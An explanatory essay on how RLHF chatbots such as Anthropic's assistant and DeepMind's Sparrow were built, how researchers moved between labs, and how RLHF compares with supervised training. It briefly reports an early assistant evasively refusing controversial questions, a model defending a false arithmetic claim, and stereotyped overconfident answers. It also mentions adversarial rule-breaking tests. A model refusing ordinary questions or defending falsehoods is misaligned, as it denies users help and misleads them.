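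Even after the fix, Anthropic's harmless assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, according to the paper *Constitutional AI*, which came out in December 2022, just after ChatGPT. After one objectionable message, the assistant could give evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. BlenderBot 3 had much the same fault, since it changed the subject too readily. The method in *Constitutional AI* replaced the human judgements of harm with a language model's, based on written principles, and the resulting assistant was almost never evasive.

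### Sparrow's rules

DeepMind also began with prompts. It turned Gopher, a base model with 280 billion parameters, into a chatbot called Dialogue-Prompted Gopher by giving it an example conversation. It then did the same with Chinchilla, a newer model with 70 billion parameters. The prompt for Dialogue-Prompted Chinchilla had the assistant call itself a genius, but unlike Anthropic's prompt, it also included refusals, such as telling a user with a tingling leg to ask a doctor.

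DeepMind had already used RLHF for GopherCite, which answered single questions and supported each answer with a quotation from a source. Sparrow extended this to whole conversations. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*.

Anthropic had let crowdworkers decide what was harmful, but DeepMind wrote 23 rules for Sparrow. Some covered abuse ("Do not make statements which are threatening") and some covered staying on topic. Others barred Sparrow from giving medical advice, pretending to be human or claiming to have done things in the real world, such as sending an email. The researchers stressed that the list needed much more work before anyone used it in a product.

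People supplied two kinds of judgement. In one task, they chose the best of several replies, usually two that used a web search and two that didn't. DeepMind collected about 50,000 of these comparisons and reused another 23,000 from GopherCite. In the other task, each person saw one rule, tried to get the chatbot to break it, and then reported whether it had. DeepMind collected 14,576 of these conversations.

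Specific rules made raters' judgements more consistent. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between raters was 0.53 when they judged particular rules about harm and 0.37 when they judged whether a conversation was harmful in general. A classifier that judged each rule separately was also more accurate with half the training examples than a general classifier was with all of them. People tended to overlook some kinds of harm, such as bad financial advice, unless they were told to look for them.

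### Sparrow practises on itself

DeepMind trained two kinds of reward model on these judgements. Preference models scored replies by how much people would like them, and a rule model estimated the chance that the conversation followed a given rule.

Supervised fine-tuning came first. Chinchilla learned to imitate the replies that people had preferred, along with replies from conversations that they had rated as good and that broke no rules. Then came RLHF, in which Sparrow wrote both sides of the conversation:

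1. Training picks a conversation to continue. It may be a question from a Reddit forum, part of a real chat, or a hostile question that a language model has made up.
2. Sparrow writes the next message, playing the user, the assistant or the author of a search query.
3. The reward models score it. The assistant's replies earn points for being likeable and for following the rules, and lose a little for length.
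4. If the message is good enough, it joins the conversation, which can come up again later in training.

Conversations could grow to 12 messages this way. Anthropic trained its assistant only to write the next reply in existing conversations, so Sparrow got more practice continuing conversations shaped by its own earlier replies.

RLHF requires several large models in memory at once. DeepMind kept this manageable by retraining only the top 16 of Chinchilla's 80 layers and sharing the other 64 among the models.

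### Eight drafts, one reply

The finished Sparrow also used reranking. Suppose a user asks, "How long does a boiler last?"

1. Sparrow writes four answers without searching.
2. It writes two search queries and sends them to Google.
3. It takes two results for each query, and shortens each to a passage of up to 500 characters.
4. It writes one answer from each of the four passages.
5. The reward models score all eight answers, and the user sees the best one. If that answer came from a search, the passage appears beside it.

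The score is

$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+e^{\bar{s}}}\times\sqrt[n]{p_1\,p_2\cdots p_n}$$

Here $s$ is the preference model's score for the answer, and $\bar{s}$ is the model's average score on a separate set of examples. The fraction is roughly the chance that a person would prefer this answer to an average one. $p_1$ is the estimated chance that the answer follows the first rule, $p_2$ is the estimated chance that it follows the second, and so on for all $n$ rules. The second part multiplies these chances together and takes the $n$th root to give a kind of average.

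The table shows four of the eight drafts. The numbers are invented, and the average preference score is 0. The only two rules are not to pretend to be human and to say only plausible things.

| Draft | Searched? | $s$ | Fraction | Not posing as human | Plausible | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mine lasted 15 years, and my sister's is still going." | No | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
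| "Usually 10 to 15 years." | No | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| "Usually 10 to 15 years, or longer if you have it serviced." | Yes | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| "A boiler heats water in a closed vessel." | Yes | –1.0 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.26 |

The third draft has the highest score, $0.82\times\sqrt{0.98\times0.95}=0.79$, so the user sees that answer with its source. Sparrow also uses these scores to choose whether to show evidence at all. In tests, this choice matched raters' views on whether an answer needed evidence around 90% of the time.

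One clear violation lowers the score much less with 23 rules than with two, which is a weakness of the formula. If the draft about the sister has a 4% chance of following one rule and a 98% chance of following each of the other 22, the second part of the formula is still 0.85. The draft's final score would be 0.62, just above the 0.61 for the plain "Usually 10 to 15 years". LaMDA removed any draft that fell below its safety threshold, however good it was otherwise. Sparrow's formula had no such cut-off, so Sparrow depended more on its training to avoid writing drafts that broke a rule.

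### What did RLHF add, and what did reranking add?

Glaese and colleagues compared three versions of Chinchilla: one with only a prompt, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with RLHF as well. They tested each with and without reranking of eight drafts. (The RLHF version always reranked at least two, one with a search and one without.)

To measure helpfulness, DeepMind started conversations from 200 questions. Half came from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, and half from people told to ask Sparrow factual questions. Raters saw three replies at a time, one from the model under test and two from prompted models, one that always searched and one that never did. This kept raters from simply choosing whichever reply came with a source. To measure safety, DeepMind had people try to make each model break one of 18 rules.

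The version that combined RLHF with reranking of eight drafts was the most popular with raters and broke rules least often. When people tried to make it break a rule, it broke that rule in 8% of conversations. Reranking made all three versions more popular with raters, and both kinds of training made the model break fewer rules than the prompted version did.

Another experiment tested RLHF without searching or reranking. Training on preferences alone made people like the replies much more, but the model broke the rules more often than before. Adding the rule scores and hostile conversations to the training reduced violations, and people still clearly preferred the replies to those of the prompted model. Anthropic had also found that pleasing people conflicted with avoiding harm.

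Evidence was different. Raters checked whether each answer that came with a source was plausible and whether the source supported it:

| Version | How it decided whether to search | Answers that passed both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Always searched | 61% |
| Prompt only | The model chose | 70% |
| Prompt only | Best of eight drafts | 71% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model chose | 57% |
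| Supervised fine-tuning | Best of eight drafts | 76% |
| RLHF | Best of two drafts | 68% |
| RLHF (Sparrow) | Best of eight drafts | 78% |

Reranking accounts for most of the improvement here. It added 19 points to the supervised model, and going from two drafts to eight added ten points to the RLHF model. With eight drafts each, the RLHF model was only two points ahead of the supervised one. That is well within the margin of error, since Sparrow's figure comes from 220 answers. (The margin of 2.8 points printed beside it is one standard error, although the paper calls it a 90% interval. A 90% interval would be about 4.6 points either way.)

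The RLHF model's 11-point lead over the supervised model (68% to 57%) can't all be credited to RLHF, because the RLHF model also used the reward models to choose between two drafts and the supervised model didn't. Even the prompted model, which wasn't itself fine-tuned, scored 71% when the reward models chose from eight drafts.

A company that had trained reward models but never tried reinforcement learning could thus have built a chatbot that cited its sources about as well as Sparrow did, but it would have had to generate eight drafts and run two searches for every question.

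Sparrow was no better than GopherCite at supporting its answers. On 121 questions from GopherCite's test, 54% of Sparrow's answers passed both checks, compared with 59% of GopherCite's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Raters still preferred Sparrow's answers 63% of the time. Sparrow could also handle follow-up questions, which GopherCite couldn't.

### What they still got wrong

Sparrow's answers could be false even when they had a source. Asked for the most performed Shakespeare play, it answered that *A Midsummer Night's Dream* had been staged 118 times. The passage shown with the answer gave that number, but the count covered only a sample of 1,000 productions. In a small check of ordinary conversations, some of the researchers judged about 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true, without considering whether they were helpful. They could easily get false statements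 from Sparrow when they tried.

Training didn't reduce violations of the rules on stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, insults and microaggressions (subtle expressions of prejudice). To protect the raters, Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these rules. They also noticed that Sparrow could often find a convincing web page to support a medical answer it shouldn't have given.

RLHF made Sparrow less likely to answer "I don't know" when it should. One test of social bias includes questions that don't contain enough information to answer, so that is the right response. The prompted model got 87% of these questions right, but the RLHF model got only 65%, and its wrong answers tended to follow stereotypes.

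Anthropic's assistant had no search tool and could be confidently wrong about very simple things. When a researcher asked whether five is greater than seven, it answered yes. The researcher pointed out that seven is five plus two, and it defended its answer with nonsense about comparing the numbers "in isolation". The preference model had a similar flaw. It scored a detailed but inaccurate account of American presidential elections much higher than an honest "I don't know". However, people had written both replies, which may have been unlike anything in the model's training data.

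Anthropic's assistant was much closer than Sparrow to a usable chatbot for everyday tasks. Anthropic's crowdworkers had asked for help with any kind of text, while DeepMind had concentrated on factual questions and didn't test whether Sparrow could write a letter. In one conversation published in April 2022, a researcher asked Anthropic's model to write an email to a job candidate who had impressed the company so much that it wanted to offer her a more senior role. The model wrote a polite, well-organised email, then added a warning, at the researcher's request, that the only drink in the cafeteria was Kool-Aid. The researchers thought it could have handled the delicate parts better, but it could almost certainly have written a simpler letter, such as one to a landlord about a boiler.

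## How independent of OpenAI were the other laboratories?

In their work on RLHF, Anthropic and DeepMind weren't very independent of OpenAI. Anthropic's founders included people who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, who built up OpenAI's team for applying RLHF to language models, later helped supervise Sparrow at DeepMind. We know of no such ties at Google, Meta or BigScience. Google built LaMDA and FLAN, Meta built BlenderBot 3, and BigScience built T0, all without reinforcement learning.

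Independence matters here because three laboratories had RLHF assistants by the end of 2022, which makes the method look inevitable. If they developed it separately, a fourth laboratory would probably have done so too. But if one group developed it and its members then took jobs at all three, the method was discovered only once.

### The people who moved

Paul Christiano first wrote about training AI on human judgements in 2015. By his own account, most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought the idea impractical because human judgements are expensive. When he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered simulating the judgements, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that using real people would be more persuasive.

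Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, three of the resulting paper's six authors, worked at DeepMind. The two laboratories developed RLHF together, so DeepMind didn't originally get it from OpenAI.

In mid-2017 Christiano and Alec Radford, who later led the work on the first GPT, tried RLHF on an older type of language model. Irving, who joined OpenAI that summer, told 80,000 Hours that it hadn't worked. In 2018 he started a larger team, whose first results Ziegler and colleagues published in September 2019. A month later Irving was at DeepMind, where he led the Scalable Alignment Team, according to LawZero's short biography *Geoffrey Irving*.

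Christiano took over the team at OpenAI. When he left in early 2021, Leike, who had come from DeepMind, succeeded him, so the two laboratories had in effect swapped the leaders of this work.

Amodei and Tom Brown, who had co-written both the 2017 and 2019 papers, took the method to Anthropic. They had also worked on GPT-3, introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). That paper and Anthropic's April 2022 RLHF paper each have 31 authors, with eight in common.

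### What they took with them

Bai and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's reinforcement learning followed the approach of OpenAI's 2020 paper on summaries, which Amodei had co-written. They used the preference model's raw score as the reward because earlier work had done so and it was simple, although they saw "no good reason" to. Two teams working separately would be less likely to share an arbitrary choice like this than the general idea of training on human comparisons. The learning algorithm, PPO, was also OpenAI's.

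DeepMind's first RLHF system for language was GopherCite. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues described it in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* in March 2022, the same month as the InstructGPT paper and six months before GopherCite's successor, Sparrow. They said their training followed the OpenAI papers of 2019 and 2020 and the joint paper of 2017. Irving was one of the 11 authors.

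GopherCite wasn't a copy of InstructGPT. Menick and colleagues at DeepMind must have started well before the InstructGPT paper came out, because by the time they published they had completed six rounds of collecting judgements and retraining the models. While they were working, OpenAI published WebGPT, a similar system that also used RLHF and cited web pages. The DeepMind team noted that many of their findings agreed with OpenAI's. Of the systems covered here, GopherCite and WebGPT come closest to a simultaneous discovery, but both teams had started from the same earlier papers.

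Irving described the connection in episode 16 (2022) of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. He, Christiano and Amodei had wanted to test safety methods in which people and machines talk problems through, which required language models. He said he had "carried that forward at DeepMind". He also accepted that such work improves AI capabilities and might speed up the arrival of very powerful AI.

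Sparrow also drew on Anthropic's work. Glaese and colleagues adapted Anthropic's aim of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, replacing "honest" with "correct", and thanked Deep Ganguli, an Anthropic researcher, for comments on a draft. But a good deal was their own, including the separate rules and Sparrow's practice conversations with itself. Their learning algorithm, A2C, came from DeepMind, and the 2017 paper had used it for Atari games.

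People and ideas also came to OpenAI from other laboratories. The acknowledgements in OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT include Jacob Menick, first author on the GopherCite paper, and Barret Zoph and Liam Fedus, who had both worked on large language models at Google.

### Which systems used RLHF?

| System | RLHF? | Staff from OpenAI's RLHF work | Source of the training method | Debt to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
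| LaMDA | No | None known | Google's own chatbot research | Small, since Meena came out first |
| FLAN | No | None known | Google, with similar work elsewhere | A model to beat |
| T0 | No | None known | Research on multitask training | A model to beat |
| BlenderBot 3 | No | None known | Meta's earlier chatbots | Large, through its base model |
| Anthropic's second assistant | Yes | Amodei, Brown and others | OpenAI's 2020 paper | Eight authors in common |
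| GopherCite | Yes | Irving | The papers of 2017, 2019 and 2020 | Some, through DeepMind's priorities |
| Sparrow | Yes | Irving | GopherCite, OpenAI and Anthropic | Some, through DeepMind's priorities |

Every system with RLHF came from a laboratory that employed someone who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, and as far as we know, none of the other systems came from such a laboratory. But the RLHF systems came from only two laboratories, so a single RLHF system from a laboratory without that connection would have broken the pattern.

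There are at least two explanations for this. RLHF may have been hard enough, or looked unpromising enough, that it spread only when people who believed in it changed jobs. Or the other laboratories may have been able to use it but not seen the need, and researchers who were keen on it went to work where others were already doing it. The second explanation is more plausible for Google than for BigScience. Google was already choosing LaMDA's replies by predicted human ratings, and the remaining step was to use those predictions as a reward. BigScience hadn't collected any ratings of T0's answers to train on.

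The table leaves out Character.AI, whose training method is unpublished.

OpenAI influenced even the systems that didn't use RLHF. Meta designed BlenderBot 3's base model, OPT-175B, to roughly match GPT-3 in size and performance. The journalist Karen Hao reports that DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3, and that researchers at Meta responded to it by scraping together computing power after their managers had turned them down.

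GPT-3 was a base model, but OpenAI's work on it wasn't entirely separate from its work on RLHF. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a language model good enough for people to interact with and give feedback on. If the hope of using human feedback was one reason for building bigger models, then without RLHF, GPT-3 might have come later, and so might some of the systems that look independent. The delay would probably have been short, since several people at OpenAI had other reasons to want bigger models.

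### Who else had a large language model?

By November 2022 many companies had the raw material for a chatbot, and some had trained their models for conversation or instructions.

| Developer | What it had before ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Cohere (Canada) | Language models for sale, and a test version of Command, which followed instructions |
| AI21 Labs (Israel) | Jurassic-1, a base model with 178 billion parameters, on sale since August 2021 |
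| Baidu (China) | PLATO-XL, a chatbot with 11 billion parameters, and a much larger general model, ERNIE 3.0 Titan |
| Naver (South Korea) | HyperCLOVA, a large Korean model, which it used for a service that phones older people living alone |
| Zhipu and Tsinghua University (China) | GLM-130B, with some instruction tasks mixed into its original training |

None of the five is known to have had an RLHF assistant at that point. They weren't fully independent of one another either, since some of GLM-130B's instruction tasks came from the collection BigScience had made for T0.

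In October 2022 CarperAI, an offshoot of the volunteer collective EleutherAI, announced that it would use RLHF to train an open model in the style of InstructGPT. RLHF had therefore begun to spread beyond OpenAI's former staff before ChatGPT made it famous. But CarperAI was openly following OpenAI's method, so its project is evidence of how easily others could copy RLHF, not of whether they would have invented it.

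The survey shows that supervised chatbots and instruction-following models were common, and that companies in several countries could build them. RLHF was much rarer.

### Do Anthropic and DeepMind count?

Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, argued about this soon after ChatGPT came out. Habryka thought that RLHF explained most of ChatGPT's success and that nobody else had been about to do the same. He said that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had an RLHF pipeline except Anthropic, which he didn't count because so many of its people had come from OpenAI.

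He was right about Anthropic if the question is whether RLHF would have existed without OpenAI's research, because Anthropic's assistant was more like a second product of the same team than a separate discovery. But Anthropic is still evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI had merely kept ChatGPT to itself (A), since in that case it doesn't matter where Anthropic's staff had learned the method.

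Habryka's claim about other laboratories was wrong as he put it, because DeepMind was focused on capabilities and had published two RLHF systems by September 2022. He later said he would be more impressed by RLHF teams that hadn't come out of Christiano's organisation and weren't entangled with his opinions. DeepMind's Sparrow doesn't meet that stricter standard because of Irving's involvement.

Leike, Martic and Legg were working on learning from human preferences at DeepMind before Irving joined, and they might have moved on to language models without him. This is modest evidence that DeepMind would have had RLHF even if OpenAI had stuck to supervised training (B). It isn't evidence that DeepMind would have had RLHF if no safety-motivated researcher had taken up the method (C), because safety was a large part of why these three worked on it.

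Christiano thought somebody was definitely going to do RLHF sooner or later. His team had done it before it mattered much commercially, and he thought others would have done it once it did. If the field had gone without RLHF, he thought, it would most likely have been because cruder methods worked just as well, not because nobody tried it. His main example was John Schulman, a reinforcement learning expert who had turned to language models after GPT-3's success and whose team Christiano credited with ChatGPT. Christiano expected that Schulman would have done RLHF or something equally good.

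Habryka was unimpressed because Schulman also cared about safety. Habryka guessed that Schulman would have left RLHF alone if someone had argued forcefully that it removed an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this and said Schulman wanted to make useful things.

Schulman's career supports each of them on a different point. According to Stanford HAI, he led the creation of ChatGPT, then co-led the team that prepared models for OpenAI's products until 2024, and later worked on alignment at Anthropic. So he did care about safety, as Habryka said. But he stayed in charge of commercial models for well over a year after ChatGPT made their effect on the industry obvious, so a warning about commercialisation probably would not have stopped him.

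Another weakness of the example is that Schulman worked alongside the people who had developed RLHF. He was the last-named author of the WebGPT paper, so he was using the method by December 2021, but he didn't have to think of it himself. His work is good evidence that OpenAI would have kept using RLHF without Christiano's continued involvement, but weaker evidence that it would have started without Christiano, and it tells us very little about other companies.

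### What can simultaneous discoveries show?

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that if one scientist doesn't make a discovery, another usually will. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 discoveries made independently by more than one person, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. OpenAI and Anthropic wouldn't count as independent discoverers by Merton's standard.

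Merton also explained that once someone publishes a discovery, others who were on the way to it stop or build on the published version. From 2017, anyone who wanted to train AI on human preferences could read how to do it and had little reason to reinvent the method. We would therefore expect few independent RLHF systems in 2022 whether or not the method was inevitable. Work done outside OpenAI before RLHF reached large language models is more useful evidence.

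Other laboratories were doing quite a lot of work on learning from human feedback. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm took the same basic approach as work by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, which had dealt with much simpler problems. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) lists several early projects on language, including one on training dialogue systems with human advice. It also lists a 2018 paper by Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, who trained a model to predict people's ratings of 800 translations and then used it as the reward for a translation system. Their method was essentially RLHF, though they didn't call it that, and it came a year before the work of Ziegler and colleagues.

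Researchers outside OpenAI also used a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Natasha Jaques and colleagues used one in 2017 to train a program that wrote melodies. In 2019 Jaques and another team, mostly at MIT, used the idea in chatbots, with rewards based on signs that people were enjoying the conversation. Safety from very powerful AI doesn't seem to have been the main motive for any of this work. Some of these researchers could have read OpenAI's 2017 paper, so their work may not all have been independent, but academics had found most parts of the method by 2019.

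That supports Christiano's "sooner or later" better than it supports "soon". Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, showed why in 1963 with a comparison to picking apples. Suppose 1,000 blindfolded people each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples. The expected share of apples with $k$ hands on them is about

$$P(k)=\frac{e^{-1}}{k!}$$

This gives about 184 apples with two hands on them and 61 with three, a ratio of three to one, which is fairly close to Merton's 3.5 to one. But about 368 apples have no hand on them, so a field can produce plenty of simultaneous discoveries and still miss many others that were within reach.

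Researchers already knew the idea of RLHF but lacked a language model good enough to make it worthwhile, so applying it to large models didn't depend on a lucky discovery. Christiano and Radford's attempt failed in 2017 and an attempt with GPT-2 succeeded two years later, which fits this explanation. By 2022 companies in at least six countries had language models far larger than GPT-2, so another team would probably have tried RLHF on one of them even if OpenAI never had.

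## Could supervised training alone have produced a usable chatbot?

Supervised training alone could probably have produced a usable chatbot, though a somewhat worse one. OpenAI's main instruction-following model for much of 2022 was supervised, and outside users assumed it had been trained with RLHF. In 2023 other groups trained assistants only on good examples, and these did well against OpenAI's older models. It is much harder to say how often a supervised chatbot would have misbehaved in public. The best-known case, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, went badly at first, but it isn't a clean test of supervised training.

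### What each step added to InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues compared four versions of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3: the base model, the base model with a good prompt, a model with supervised fine-tuning, and InstructGPT, which was also trained with RLHF. Labellers preferred each version to the one before it.

Working Anthropic's Elo formula backwards turns InstructGPT's win rates into leads on a common scale.

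| InstructGPT compared with | How often labellers preferred InstructGPT | Lead in Elo points | Range allowed by the margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% | 300 | 265–345 |
| GPT-3 with a good prompt | 71 ± 4% | 155 | 125–190 |
| The supervised model | 73.4 ± 2% | 175 | 160–195 |

Subtracting these leads from one another does not reliably give the value of each step. It produces a plausible result for plain GPT-3, putting the supervised model 125 points ahead, but it also puts the supervised model 20 points behind the prompted GPT-3, which labellers had ranked lower.

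Chance could explain this, since the two ranges overlap. A deeper problem is that Elo assumes a single number can describe how good a model is. Suppose InstructGPT always writes emails that deserve 8 out of 10. A model that always writes 7s would lose every comparison with it. A model that writes 9s half the time and 1s the other half would lose only half of them, although most people would rather have the 7s. A win rate measures how often one answer is worse than another, not how much worse. InstructGPT's 73% could therefore mean that RLHF made most answers slightly better, or a smaller number much better.

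The comparison was also a little unfair to supervised training, because InstructGPT had more human work behind it. Contractors wrote answers for about 13,000 prompts, and both models learned from those. They then ranked answers to 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, which helped the supervised model only by letting the researchers choose which version of it to keep. A company that didn't know about RLHF could have spent the same money on more and better examples. Nobody has published results for GPT-3 trained that way.

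Supervised fine-tuning took about 0.13% of the computation used to train GPT-3, and the RLHF model took about 1.6%, so computing requirements wouldn't have decided the choice between them.

Labellers in the paper also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3, which was more than 100 times bigger. People often cite this result in favour of RLHF, but the small model had gone through supervised fine-tuning too. The result therefore shows the value of human data in general, without showing how much of that value needed reinforcement learning.

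### text-davinci-002 against text-davinci-003

On 28 November 2022, OpenAI added text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, to its API alongside the supervised text-davinci-002, so customers could compare the two methods. Both models belonged to the GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI's documentation, as quoted in Microsoft Learn's *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?*, describes the newer model only as an improvement on the older one.

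Some of the older model's training examples were top-rated answers from earlier models. Suppose a model writes ten emails to a landlord and one is excellent. If the next model learns only from excellent emails like that one, it will write them more often, perhaps three times in ten, even though no person has written any. Repeating this process gives some of the benefit of human ratings without a reinforcement learning algorithm.

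Commenters on Paul Christiano's January 2023 post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* disagreed about whether fine-tuning a model on highly rated outputs still counts as supervised training. One considered it a form of reinforcement learning, because the model keeps moving towards whatever people rate highly. Others found this an odd use of the term. If OpenAI had done only supervised training, the label would matter less than whether the company would have thought of this method. It very likely would have, since Google had already fine-tuned LaMDA on conversation that its rating models had selected.

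The most detailed comparison from the time is Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*. Scale isn't a neutral judge, since it supplied OpenAI with human feedback for the new model, but some of its results were unflattering:

- **Sorting reviews, with examples.** Both models labelled 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral, with four worked examples in the prompt. The supervised model got 91.6% right and the RLHF model 87.2%. That is a difference of 11 reviews, which could be luck.
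- **Sorting reviews, without examples.** Here the RLHF model scored over 30% higher than the supervised one. It did about as well as the supervised model had done with examples.
- **Explaining the answer.** Scale's workers judged 100 explanations and preferred the RLHF model's about 75% of the time, even though only the supervised model had an example to follow.
- **Poems.** The RLHF model could rhyme on request. The supervised model mostly couldn't.
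- **Summaries.** The RLHF model's were about 65% longer. Asked for a single sentence, it used 42 words on average, compared with 23.

The second result matters more for a chatbot, because laypeople ask for things without supplying worked examples, and the RLHF model was clearly better at those requests. But OpenAI hasn't published everything it changed between the two models, and commenters under Christiano's post pointed out that the newer one might also have had different data or other improvements. The gap between the models is therefore closer to an upper limit on what RLHF added than to an estimate of it.

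One commenter ran a few small Turing tests with text-davinci-002 and thought the results were poor, then tried ChatGPT on its first day and found it much better at dialogue. Another thought ChatGPT was about as good as text-davinci-003 but more annoying. The first commenter's impression may be largely due to the example conversations that OpenAI's trainers wrote as supervised data for ChatGPT.

Some users also mistook a supervised model for one trained with RLHF. Before *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* revealed that text-davinci-002 hadn't gone through RLHF, its author had spent months discussing the model's odd habits with dozens of people, all of whom assumed RLHF had caused them. In *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, a later forum thread about whether OpenAI had misled people deliberately, one participant challenged the others to name anybody who had read the January 2022 announcement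 correctly before OpenAI clarified it that October. Another replied that OpenAI hadn't exactly lied but had done little to clear up the confusion. People who used the model every day found nothing in its behaviour that showed it was supervised. This is only modest evidence that the two methods gave similar results, since these users had no RLHF version of GPT-3.5 to compare it with.

### Christiano against Habryka

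Christiano wrote in his post that RLHF wasn't very important commercially at that point, because "Imitation learning works nearly as well". In the comments, he said he thought ChatGPT's effect on the world would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues, and that the difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 was real but modest.

Oliver Habryka disagreed. He thought RLHF was much more flexible, so writing good enough examples for supervised training would have been much harder. He also thought supervised training gave a company less control over details, such as keeping the model from making controversial remarks, which he saw as the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

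Christiano answered that OpenAI had almost certainly collected supervised data anyway, and that examples give finer control over what a model does. Supervised fine-tuning just produced somewhat worse results. He thought the main problem with earlier chatbots was that their underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5.

Christiano seems to have been right about how difficult it was to write examples. OpenAI had trainers write conversations for ChatGPT, and within a few months much smaller organisations were producing similar data. Habryka's other point is harder to dismiss, because a company deciding whether to launch a chatbot worries mostly about its worst replies.

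### Assistants trained on good examples after 2022

Several groups built assistants in 2023 without using RLHF or training on ChatGPT's answers. The software company Databricks had its employees write about 15,000 examples for Dolly 2.0. Volunteers wrote the conversations for OpenAssistant, an open project. Meta made LIMA by fine-tuning a Llama model with 65 billion parameters on only about 1,000 carefully chosen or written examples. People judged LIMA's answers at least as good as those of text-davinci-003 in 65% of comparisons, and at least as good as GPT-4's in 43%.

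Alpaca and Vicuna, two chatbots from the same spring, are weaker evidence. Stanford researchers trained Alpaca on 52,000 examples written by text-davinci-003, and Vicuna's developers used conversations between people and ChatGPT. Both chatbots were trained with supervised learning, but they imitated models that had gone through RLHF. Without RLHF, the answers they learned from would not have existed.

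*In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) compared several of these approaches. Guanaco had only supervised fine-tuning, on about 9,000 OpenAssistant examples, while Meta trained Llama-2-chat with both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Han also tested the Llama 2 base model without further training, first with the bare request and then with about nine worked examples in the prompt, which a program picked from a large collection to suit each request. GPT-4 judged the answers to 300 requests for things like creative writing and brainstorming.

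| Model | Training after next-word prediction | Won against text-davinci-003 | Won or drew against ChatGPT (June 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13 billion | None | 11.4% | – |
| Guanaco, 13 billion | SFT | 76.9% | 32.3% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion, with examples in the prompt | None | 78.4% | 38.0% |
| Llama-2-chat, 13 billion | SFT and RLHF | 84.1% | 58.0% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion, with examples in the prompt | None | 88.5% | 53.7% |

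Guanaco, a small supervised model, beat text-davinci-003, OpenAI's RLHF model of November 2022, about three times out of four. Its win rate against that model was seven points lower than that of Llama-2-chat, which was trained with RLHF, but against ChatGPT it was 26 points lower. The gap between supervised training and RLHF therefore looks small or large depending on the opponent, which is another reason not to read too much into a single win rate.

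RLHF did not account for all of that gap. Guanaco started from the first Llama and Llama-2-chat from the second, which is a better base model. Llama-2-chat also had far more human data, about 2.9 million comparisons according to Han. On the other hand, GPT-4 is a questionable judge, since language models tend to favour long answers.

The rows for the Llama 2 base model are surprising because nine examples took it from useless to roughly the level of Guanaco without changing the model. ChatGPT had written the answers in those examples, so this test has some of Alpaca's weakness. But nine answers can't teach a model much beyond format and tone, so it must already have had the ability to write the replies. The 13-billion-parameter model could at least sometimes write a rhyming poem about the first ten chemical elements, so rhyming on request doesn't always require RLHF. The examples did have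 to be relevant, since picking them at random lowered the win rate from 78.4% to 62.9%.

All of these systems used base models from 2023, so they are limited evidence about 2022. When Han tried the same method on the first Llama, the win rate was only 36.7%, although that model had room for only about three examples. Supervised training would presumably have worked less well on GPT-3 than on Llama 2. By early 2022, however, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-3.5 and was already selling its own supervised model.

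### Failures that ordinary tests miss

Nearly all the evidence so far is about average quality, which can hide rare bad behaviour. If a chatbot gives one appalling reply in every thousand, a test with 300 requests has only a 26% chance of catching any. But if a million people each get ten replies, around 10,000 of those replies will be appalling, and newspapers will soon report some of them.

One commenter under Christiano's post, who admitted to being poorly informed, guessed that RLHF improves good replies only modestly but does more to prevent bad ones. The way the two methods work makes this plausible. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on polite emails to landlords but never on rude ones marked as wrong, so rude emails become less likely only because polite ones take up more of the probability. In RLHF the model writes its own emails during training, and the occasional rude one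 gets a low score from the reward model, which directly makes that kind of email less likely. This works only for failures that come up during training and that the reward model detects, which is why Anthropic and DeepMind paid people to provoke their models.

The InstructGPT paper gives this idea little support. Labellers rated the supervised model's writing the least toxic. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it was writing very short or broken replies, which are hard to find offensive, and labellers also liked its replies least in that test. On tasks where the answer should use only the information provided, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But the paper's chart shows that the supervised models did this less often than the RLHF models.

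OpenAI hadn't really used RLHF to prevent harm at that stage, though. Labellers prioritised helpfulness during training, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the models' greatest limitation was perhaps that they usually did what the user asked, even if it could hurt someone. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3. The paper therefore doesn't show how much RLHF helps when a company does use it to prevent bad behaviour. DeepMind did use it that way, and got its best results with Sparrow by combining RLHF with reranking.

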